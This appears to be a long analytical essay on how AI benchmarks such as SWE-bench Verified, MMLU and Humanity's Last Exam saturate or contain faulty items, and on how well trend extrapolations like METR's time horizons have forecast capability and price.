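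The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, and the true share could be higher because the engineers didn't audit the other 362 tasks. If no model could pass the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. A model that scored 80.9% and failed all 82 would have solved about 97% of the remaining 418 tasks.

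But some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one Django task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Its training data seems to have included information about the later release.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number. OpenAI published examples but no count of affected tasks, so the effect on scores is unknown. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same.

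Epoch AI had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks, or 25 to 50, were flawed. One of its reasons was that maintainers had accepted all the original fixes. This shows that the original fixes were good, but not that a different good fix would pass the tests. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labelled the benchmark "Flawed". The label comes from Benchmark Reviews, an auditing programme that Stewart announced in October.

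### Scores above the supposed ceiling

Models have since scored far above the supposed ceiling of 83.6%. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard of 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 has 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%, and 13 other models also exceed 83.6%. Opus 5 failed 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers considered faulty. Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated.

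A model may pass a faulty task for at least three reasons, and the score alone doesn't show which one applies. The model may remember the original fix, it may guess the hidden requirement from the surrounding code, or the task may have been fairer than the engineers thought. They described the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so a very good model might be able to solve some of them.

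The time a task takes a person no longer predicts whether the best models will fail it. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, solved 90% of tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes and 43% of those that would take one to four hours. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 97% of the shorter tasks and 98% of the longer ones. Faulty tests could explain this if they caused most of the few remaining failures, but so could memorised fixes.

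The same uncertainty affects price comparisons. In Vals AI's tests, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored 76.4% at $1.05 per task. DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the end of July 2026, scored 88.8% for about one cent, so the price of scoring at least 76.4% fell roughly 100-fold in eight months. If the newer model had seen more of the fixes in training, part of that fall comes from recalling them. Price trends on a saturated benchmark are therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the cheap models haven't memorised it.

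Tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three projects, which account for 95 of the 500 tasks, to review AI-written fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have refused to merge many of these fixes. A high score can therefore overstate how much of the work is usable, even if no test rejects a correct solution.

### The replacement

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a similar benchmark with longer tasks, because its models showed fewer signs of having memorised it. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these and a researcher made the final decisions, confirming 200 as broken. Software engineers who reviewed the same tasks identified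 249 as broken.

The record on SWE-Bench Pro had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 solved tasks. Only 482 tasks are sound by the engineers' count, so the top model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Tests that cover too little can explain some of these passes, because they accept incomplete fixes. But the engineers gave this as the most common problem for only 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of the passes were on tasks with a different main fault.

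Subtracting the share of broken tasks from 100% doesn't give a reliable ceiling on scores for this kind of benchmark. Overly strict tests lower scores and lenient tests raise them, but a model that remembers the solution can pass either kind. The audits may also have missed many lenient tests, because OpenAI's first audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail with the audit results, the hidden requirements, checks for leaked tasks, and a second score on a cleaner subset. The second score would have been useful in February, when a score of 80.9% could have meant anything from 77% to 97% on the 418 tasks without known faults. It would help less now, because Opus 5's 97.0% implies a score between 96.4% and 100% on the same tasks, which leaves at most 3.6 points for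 improvement, compared with 3.0 on the full set.

### MMLU and GPQA Diamond

MMLU took about five years to go from being hard for the best models to being nearly useless for comparing them. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, estimates that around 6.5% of the questions have errors and that the highest honest score is about 93%. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and most developers have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

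Lee suggests that differences within that range could be random noise. Errors in the answer key and differences in how testers run the benchmark are more likely explanations than chance in the choice of questions. Chance can't be the main source, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a score of 90% has a standard error of only a quarter of a point.

A newer check found far fewer wrong answer keys. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Of 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong key, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases.

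Those 63 are only 1.2% of the questions, which would put the ceiling near 99%. The two estimates probably measure different things. A search for questions where the models' answers differ from the key will miss a wrong key if the models have memorised it or give different answers from one another. The 6.5% presumably also includes questions with unclear wording or more than one defensible answer. Models can still get some of these right by luck, so 93% is only a rough ceiling. A solver who answered every sound question correctly and guessed among four options on the rest would score about 95%.

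GPQA Diamond has no comparable audit. Its top score of 96.3% suggests that few of its answer keys are wrong, but models have had years to learn its public questions, and they also passed many coding tasks that reviewers considered broken.

Test settings also affect scores. The Decoder reports a comparison in which one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond depending on the configuration. That is a difference of about 12 questions, and the best model misses only about seven. Widely used testing programs phrase the questions differently and set different levels of randomness in the answers. The effect should be smaller for a model that gets nearly everything right, but rankings near the top are only meaningful if one tester ran all the models in the same way.

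### Humanity's Last Exam

The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam because tests such as MMLU had become too easy for models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes it as designed to be the last of its kind. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes.

A question submitted to *Humanity's Last Exam* went to human review only if several leading models had failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter, according to Scale Labs' page on the benchmark.

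A filter of this kind also lets through questions with wrong answer keys. If the contributor's answer is wrong and the models answer correctly, the question looks too hard for them. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 submissions, or 2,100 questions, had wrong keys. If nearly all of them passed, they would make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that went to human reviewers. The reviewers would then have had to find the errors in highly specialised questions.

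In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the answers to around 30% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's team partly reproduced the result. If every subject had the same error rate, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 70%. If only chemistry and biology had errors, it would score around 95%, because those subjects make up less than a fifth of the exam.

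The organisers had already tried to clean up the exam by running a bug bounty until March 2025 and removing questions that a model could answer by searching the web. They settled on 2,500 questions that April. Since then, the Center for AI Safety has maintained a second version, HLE-Rolling, revising it in response to outside experts and replacing some easy questions with harder ones. Scale Labs expects researchers to move to HLE-Rolling once models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original.

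The exam was not clearly saturated by the autumn of 2026. The best model on Scale Labs' leaderboard scored 54.8%, plus or minus about two points, and the next scored 46.5%. Five models shared second place because their margins of error overlapped. Since the scores still showed which model led, doubts about the exam's questions were a better reason to replace it than saturation.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in its Intelligence Index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam's creators. Half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, GPT-6 Astra 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. Opus 5.5 and Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but Opus 5.5 scored 58% on the knowledge half and Astra 50%.

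### Rebuilding an index

HLE-Diamond was one of several changes in version 5 of the index. Artificial Analysis removed three tests, added two and revised three. The new and revised tests carry 65% of the weight. For the first time, tests with private questions or answers make up most of the index (60%).

Artificial Analysis has renewed two saturated benchmarks in different ways. In AA-Omniscience, which measures knowledge and how often models make things up, it dropped saturated and public questions, rewrote faulty ones and added new ones. Scores barely changed, with a median drop of 0.6 points. It made CritPt v2 by taking the original 70 research-level physics problems and removing the 30 that seven leading models had each solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra leads on the remaining 40 with 72%.

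Removing problems that every model solves widens the gaps between scores without adding information. If two models both solve the 30 easy problems and differ by 16 points on the other 40, they differ by about 9 points on all 70. With or without the easy problems, the two models disagree on the same problems, so a paired test gives the same result.

The gap between the best model overall and the best in the open-weight group grew from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. However, Kimi's weights had not yet been released. The best model that anyone could download scored 32, which makes the gap 26 points. The published scores show which tests account for the 12-point gap.

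| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (new) | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond (revised) | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (new) | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt v2 subset (revised) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |
| The five other tests | 50% | – | – | about 1 or less |

Nearly all of the gap comes from four new or revised tests that together make up half of the index's weight. Kimi has the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which stayed in the index.

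If the old index hid an existing difference by compressing the scale, other gaps between scores should have grown by a similar factor in the new index. Artificial Analysis reports that the gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 to 29 points, and that GPT-6.1 Sol's doubled. The scale therefore seems to have stretched by a factor of about 1.5 to 2, which would turn a 3-point gap into one of 4 to 6 points.

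By this estimate, compression explains at most a third of the nine extra points, and the choice of tasks explains the rest. The estimate is rough, because extra effort may raise scores more on the new tasks than it did on the old ones, and compression may have been worse between the strongest models. Dropping 30 problems from CritPt added less than a point if both models solve those problems, and it is the only change whose effect can be calculated directly.

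A gap that comes from the choice of tasks can still reflect a real difference between models. FrontierCode grades whether a maintainer would merge the model's change, which is closer to what a software company needs than passing a few hidden tests. Its tasks are also private. If developers of open-weight models tuned them more closely to public tests than other developers did, the old 3-point gap understated the difference. But Kimi may be weaker at scientific work than at other tasks, in which case the old gap is more useful to a buyer who doesn't need scientific work.

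### Costs of replacing questions

Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field has a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful benchmarks. Replacing a benchmark, even with a good one, makes it harder to follow progress over time.

In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort scored 66 on the earlier version of the index and cost $3.76 per task. On version 5 it scores no more than 55 and costs $13.04 per task. GPT-6 Astra's cost per task rose from $3.26 to $6.24. Costs rose because the new tasks take more work. If an analyst joined the two versions into one series, scores at a fixed price would appear to collapse within weeks, even though the models hadn't become worse.

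Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified series has a similar break, though the tasks stayed the same. In February 2026 it upgraded its harness and raised the token limits, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI retested the most important models, and its default chart now omits all earlier results. Retesting old models is the best way to join two versions of a benchmark, but it costs money and is impossible for models that developers have withdrawn. Artificial Analysis has launched a separate Progress Index to track capability on one continuous scale.

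Filtering questions against particular models can also bias a benchmark. Suppose two models each have an even chance on every candidate question, and the organisers keep only questions that the first model fails on a single attempt. The second model will then score about 50%, while the first appears to score zero. If the organisers test the first model again, it will also score about 50%. Some of the early rise on Humanity's Last Exam could come from this effect, because the models used to filter its questions had to fail them and later models didn't.

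The CritPt filter is fairer to the seven models involved, since all of them had solved every problem that Artificial Analysis removed. But it weakens comparisons between cheaper models, which may solve the removed problems only some of the time. Most open-weight models already score under 10% on Terminal-Bench-Science. Updating an index to suit flagship models can therefore make it less useful for measuring progress at low prices.

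The new tests are also small. The table gives the standard error of the top score, treating each task as a single right-or-wrong attempt.

| Test | Tasks | Top score | Lead over second place | Standard error of top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt v2 subset | 40 | 72% | 3 points | 7.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 63% | 4 points | 5.8 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 46% | 4 points | 4.3 points |
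| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 68% | 4 points | 1.5 points |

Repeated runs, paired comparisons and averaging all reduce these errors, but a 3-point lead on CritPt still amounts to little more than one problem. Together, the four tests add about 1.3 points of standard error to a model's index score, so Opus 5.5's one-point lead over Astra is very weak evidence of a real difference, while its 12-point lead over Kimi is far too large to be chance.

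Evaluators can sometimes keep easy questions and score them more strictly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. The prompts come in families of four similar questions. The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts, which makes the test look saturated. The same five scored between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently across a family and repeated attempts.

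Much of the wider spread comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that succeeds on 98% of independent attempts will succeed four times in a row 92% of the time, while one that succeeds on 96% will do so only 85% of the time. Still, the stricter score measures something customers notice, because an assistant that fails one simple request in 25 is a nuisance to anyone who makes dozens a day. The tester also has to run every prompt several times, which makes the same questions more expensive to run.

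## Extrapolating the trends, and how past forecasts did

Forecasters usually project a benchmark trend by fitting a straight line to past results and extending it. They can fit the line to percentage scores, to log-odds or to the logarithm of cost, and the choice matters more the further ahead they look.

### Three straight lines

Gundlach and colleagues' regression implies that GPQA Diamond scores at a fixed price rise by 0.68 in log-odds per year. At that rate, if the best model at some price scores 50%, the best model at the same price a year later would score 66%, a gain of 16 points. The table extends that first year's gain in two ways.

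| Years ahead | Straight line in percentage points | Straight line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 82% | 80% |
| 3 | 98% | 88% |
| 4 | 114% | 94% |

The forecasts are only two points apart after two years, but by the fourth year the line in percentage points gives an impossible score. That line works well enough for short forecasts between about 30% and 70%, where log-odds and percentage points rise almost in proportion.

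The third method projects the price of a fixed score. If a score costs $1 per task today and its price falls 5.3-fold a year, it will cost 19 cents in a year, 3.6 cents in two and 0.7 cents in three. A straight line in log cost never projects an impossible price, because the price can keep falling without reaching zero. The projection can still be badly wrong if the rate changes, as it seems to for newly reached scores. Roodman and Bye's data imply a 37-fold fall in the first year. If that rate continued for a second year, the score would be about 1,400 times cheaper, about four times the fall that their slowing rate implies.

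### An unknown ceiling

Forecasting with ordinary log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), means assuming that a perfect solver would score 100%. If the ceiling is a lower score c, the forecaster can use ln(p/(c − p)) instead. With a ceiling of 95%, the first year's rise from 50% to 66% is a gain of 0.74 on this scale, and repeating that gain each year gives lower forecasts than ordinary log-odds do.

| Years ahead | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 95% |
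|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 88% | 86% |
| 4 | 94% | 91% |
| 5 | 97% | 93% |

On a 198-question test, a score near 90% has a standard error of about two points. The early results therefore fit both curves, and a forecaster could need four or five years of data to tell which ceiling is right.

Scores near the ceiling cause the opposite problem, because the assumed ceiling then determines the estimated rate of progress. An example is a record that goes from 93% to 94% and then to 94.5% at equal intervals.

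| Assumed ceiling | First gain in log-odds | Second gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 96% | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 100% | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The same three scores show fast, steady progress under one assumption and slow, fading progress under another. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.75 points, which is larger than the last increase, so the data can't show which assumption is right. The calculation also fails if the ceiling is set below a score that models later reach, because it then requires the logarithm of a negative number. This would have happened on SWE-bench Verified with a ceiling of 83.6%, the limit that OpenAI's audit suggested in February 2026, when models reached 97%.

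Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects WeirdML scores at both ends of the scale before fitting a trend:

corrected score = (raw score − guessing score) / (ceiling − guessing score).

For example, with a guessing score of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%. The correction is only as accurate as the two limits, which in this case came from the benchmark's developers.

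### Short windows

In Gundlach and colleagues' data, a $0.10 model matched the AIME score that a $1 model had reached about three months earlier. If prices kept falling tenfold every three months, they would fall 10,000-fold in a year, but the fit over the whole period gives a fall of about 12-fold per year.

At the general trend of 12-fold a year, prices fall by a factor of only 1.9 in three months. The remaining factor of 5.4 comes from the particular models compared, since the first may have been expensive for its score and the second unusually cheap. Extrapolating the comparison to a full year raises that factor to the fourth power, or more than 800.

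The same arithmetic applies to any error in a price comparison. If the ratio of two prices measured m months apart is wrong by a factor of k, the yearly rate is wrong by a factor of k^(12/m). A twofold error in the ratio becomes a 16-fold error in the yearly rate over a three-month window, stays twofold over a year, and shrinks to about 1.3-fold over three years. Analysts also tend to notice the most striking pairs, which are the ones with the largest errors.

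A long window averages out these accidents, but it also averages over any real change of pace.

### Scales that outlast a single test

A single benchmark seldom lasts long enough to support a long trend, so researchers have built scales that combine many. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and slope α for each benchmark. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the formula:

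expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

The index links benchmarks through models scored on more than one of them. In an invented example, two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easier benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A middle model scores 88% on the easier benchmark, which puts it two units above that difficulty, and 27% on the harder one, which puts it one unit below. The harder benchmark is therefore three units more difficult than the easier one. A new model that scores 50% on the harder benchmark is then three units more capable than the old model, even though the two models have no benchmark in common.

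In practice, Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, so no link depends on a single model. The units are arbitrary, and Lewis notes that GPT-5's capability was 2.7 on the index's original scale and is 150 on the current one. The formula has no term for cost, so a higher score counts as greater capability even when it comes from spending more.

The Progress Index from Artificial Analysis also has to stay continuous while the underlying tests change. Like any such scale, it needs some models that have been scored on both the old and the new tests. Artificial Analysis presents it as a measure of capability and reports cost separately. Cost per task varies more than 13-fold among the ten highest-scoring models listed for version 5 of its Intelligence Index, so a trend through the record scores would be a poor measure of progress at a fixed price.

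METR uses human working time as its common scale. To find the 50% time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it has software engineers attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

log-odds of success = a − b × log2(human time).

The 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by the time it takes a human, at which the model has an even chance of success. At that length the log-odds of success are zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b). If a is 4 and b is 0.5, for example, the 50% horizon is 2^8 = 256 minutes, a little over four hours. The same model's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, is about 37 minutes.

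A new task can be added to this scale as soon as it has a human time, even if no old model has attempted it. This is an advantage over the ECI, but it makes the scale depend on accurate human times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had to use an expert's value for 29% of its tasks because it had no valid timings from the engineers. The method doesn't hold cost fixed either, because it ignores how long the model takes and its equation has no term for spending.

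### How METR's tasks ran out

METR's first results, in March 2025, showed that the record time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR replaced the task suite in January 2026. The new suite, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take people at least eight hours, up from 14. METR had timed people on only five of those 31.

The new tasks changed the trend even though the models were mostly the same. The yearly factors below follow from METR's doubling times.

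| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Growth per year | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold | 89 days | 17-fold |

The new suite makes no difference in the first row, partly because METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In the other rows, it lowered the estimates for early models and raised them for recent ones. GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% or 57%, depending on the version, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The starting date matters more than the suite, since the growth rate since 2024 is more than twice the rate since 2023 on either set of tasks.

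The suite was already running short of hard tasks. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is about 12 times the lower one, a gap of 3.6 doublings, which would take about 13 months even if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the interval was so wide because an upper limit on the horizon depends on tasks that the model fails, and few of those were left. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours at least some of the time. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* accordingly called for much longer tasks.

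### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast for the end of 2026. The record horizon was then about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. By 5 March she considered that forecast much too low and guessed that the year-end horizon would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

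She had started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and added a little in case progress had sped up. The table shows what different trends would have predicted when extended 400 days from Opus 4.5's release in late November 2025.

| Trend | Doubling time | Starting horizon | Projection for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, old suite | 196 days | 4.8 hours | about 20 hours |
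| Since 2024, old suite | 109 days | 4.8 hours | about 61 hours |
| Since 2024, new suite | 89 days | 5.3 hours | about 120 hours |

METR published the new suite two weeks after Cotra's forecast, so she could not have used the last row. The middle row uses older data and is still about three times her starting point. So the projections differ mostly because they use different windows.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It added more open-ended tasks, and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every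 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

If a working week is 40 hours, Astra was at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast when OpenAI released it in September. One more doubling by the end of December would bring the record to about 80 hours, well above her January range but below her March guess. The comparison is loose because the task suite has changed again, and nobody has yet measured a horizon for the end of the year.

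A doubling time of 3.6 months, about 110 days, also lies between the January estimates of 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023. It confirms that growth remained fast but is weak evidence that the pace changed during 2026.

Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations for one task, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week therefore describes work with a checkable result, not everything a person might do in a week.

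### Which curve would have predicted best

Cotra's case supports using the shorter window, but the AIME prices support the longer one, so neither rule is reliable in general. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, to four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics index and an index based on version 2 of WeirdML. The researchers first fitted each curve to the early models only and checked its predictions for later ones, then added one more observation and repeated the test. They judged the curves mainly by their average error over the next six months.

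On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. That would explain why a single line from 2019 gave too low a prediction for 2026.

The result is less useful for predicting the next change of pace. Nobody could have fitted the second line before several reasoning models existed, and by then the jump had happened. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, and Epoch AI concludes that it cannot determine a precise growth rate. Curves that give similar forecasts for the first six months can differ widely after two years.

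The exception was WeirdML, where a single straight line fit best over the whole period. WeirdML limits models to five attempts and gives them no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for these conditions. Epoch AI also warns that the data include only about a year of models from before the change.

Some of the acceleration could also come from higher spending. Epoch AI notes that the arrival of reasoning models coincided with models using more computing power to answer, and none of the three measures that show acceleration holds cost fixed. WeirdML is only a partial check on this, because it limits the number of attempts but not the number of tokens a model uses in each one.

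### Minutes, hours and difficulty

Extrapolating time horizons with a straight line means assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They related human time to difficulty with a flexible curve, the same for every model, instead of a straight line. They also gave each task its own difficulty, so one ten-minute task could be harder than another.

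They found that the curve is nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A half-hour task in this suite was therefore only slightly harder for a model than a two-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

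To check whether the flexible curve was just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both versions of their curve were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. The improvement was largest for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

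The correction hardly changes the overall growth trend. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that it is exponential, and when they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to human time, the result was almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling. The straight-line method appears to measure ability fairly well even where its estimates in minutes are wrong.

The flat stretch is a larger problem for extrapolation. Nobody could see it from the human times alone, and tasks of several weeks could contain another one, or an unusually steep section. A model's horizon could then jump from one week to a month with little improvement, or stay near a week while the model improved a great deal. Checking for this would require timing people on the longest tasks, which are the most expensive to time.

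*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined errors in the times humans took to complete the tasks. METR treats each time as exact and bases it only on successful attempts. Counting the failed attempts too raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

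The doubling time is stable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Even an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the line by only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the latest pace. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, METR may have hired stronger engineers for its harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

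### Scales without equal units

Gregory Lewis argues that no existing scale of AI capability has equal units. On a thermometer, each degree is the same increase in temperature. Someone who scores 60% on a mathematics test probably knows more mathematics than someone who scores 40%, but is not necessarily 50% better at it. Without equal units, he argues, nobody can say whether capability is growing steadily, exponentially or more slowly than before.

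Lewis's most striking example is the time horizon. If hours measured capability directly, the step from Opus 4.5, at about five hours, to Opus 4.6, at about 12, would exceed all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is a little over one doubling. The ECI has risen roughly linearly and the time horizon exponentially, but Lewis thinks they show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes.

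The ECI's logistic curve sets the size of a unit. By assumption, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% is two, on every benchmark with the same slope. Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem for the overall trend. He worries more about the assumption that all benchmarks follow a curve of the same basic shape, and about how developers choose new tests, which they tend to design to separate the models of the day. A change in how they do this could distort several capability scales at once, so the acceleration that both the ECI and the time horizon show in 2024 may be a shared error rather than independent confirmation.

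Nguyen and Fithian's method is a partial answer. It can detect unequal units on one scale, as it did between two and 30 minutes, and correct for them. But the correction relies on a second scale, the estimated difficulty for models, which depends on its own logistic curve. The method can make the two scales consistent without showing that either has equal units in Lewis's sense.

Many forecasts don't require test scores to have equal units. A forecaster can make a definite prediction of when a model will first score 90% on a given test for less than $1, whatever the score means. The forecaster still has to choose a scale for the trend line, but can choose the one that has best predicted later results, as Epoch AI did. Another advantage of forecasting capability at a fixed price is that dollars have equal units, even if scores don't.

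Lewis's objection applies more strongly to claims about the speed of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR report that Anthropic's capabilities, as measured by the ECI, have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A forecaster can safely conclude that a line fitted to the earlier period would have predicted scores that were too low. Concluding that capability itself grew twice as fast also requires assuming that a unit at the top of the index represents the same gain in capability as one lower down.

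### Other forecasts that have met their dates

David Owen of Epoch AI ran an early test of this kind of forecasting in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024). He predicted scores from the amount of computing used to train a model, not from dates. When he extrapolated to models trained with ten times as much computing, his predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, but 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. Errors on single tasks partly cancel in an average, which is one reason to forecast composite scales.

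*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project, predicted too much progress on SWE-bench Verified. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out in August 2025 that the scenario required a score of 85% by the end of that month. The record was then about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out. It had therefore risen by about half the predicted amount in percentage points, and by 45% of it in log-odds. In February 2026 the record was still 80.9%. Faulty tasks probably explain part of the miss, which weakens it as evidence about the models' general progress.

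Another forecast was much too low. *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to forecast models' time horizons when they answer without writing out any reasoning. According to a follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the study's median prediction was that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and it forecast 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The follow-up estimates that GPT-6 Astra, released five months after the study's data end, probably already had a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes without written reasoning.

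That estimate is uncertain because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the suite's 37 benchmarks. The results below cover the 31 benchmarks with short answers.

| Treatment of the saturated tests | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use the benchmarks as they are | 150 minutes |
| Add ten imaginary benchmarks of long tasks, and assume Astra fails them all | 19 minutes |
| Leave out the saturated benchmarks | 9 minutes |

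The researchers added the imaginary benchmarks because the real suite had too few long tasks to show where Astra starts to fail. With them, the 95% interval runs from 8 minutes to an hour. A commenter objected that Astra might well solve half of any new tasks lasting two to four hours, in which case assuming it fails them all makes the estimate too low. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* acknowledges that only new, longer tasks can give a reliable figure. All three estimates in the table still exceed the 7 minutes that was forecast for 2028.

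Price trends have a shorter record. In 2024, Appenzeller estimated that the price of a fixed MMLU score falls tenfold a year. Two years later, Roodman found a similar average for running costs, 13-fold a year, though on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's 2025 median, which left out data from before 2024, was 200-fold a year. It has held up less well as a general rate, although Roodman's average also includes scores that models reached long ago, whose prices fall more slowly.

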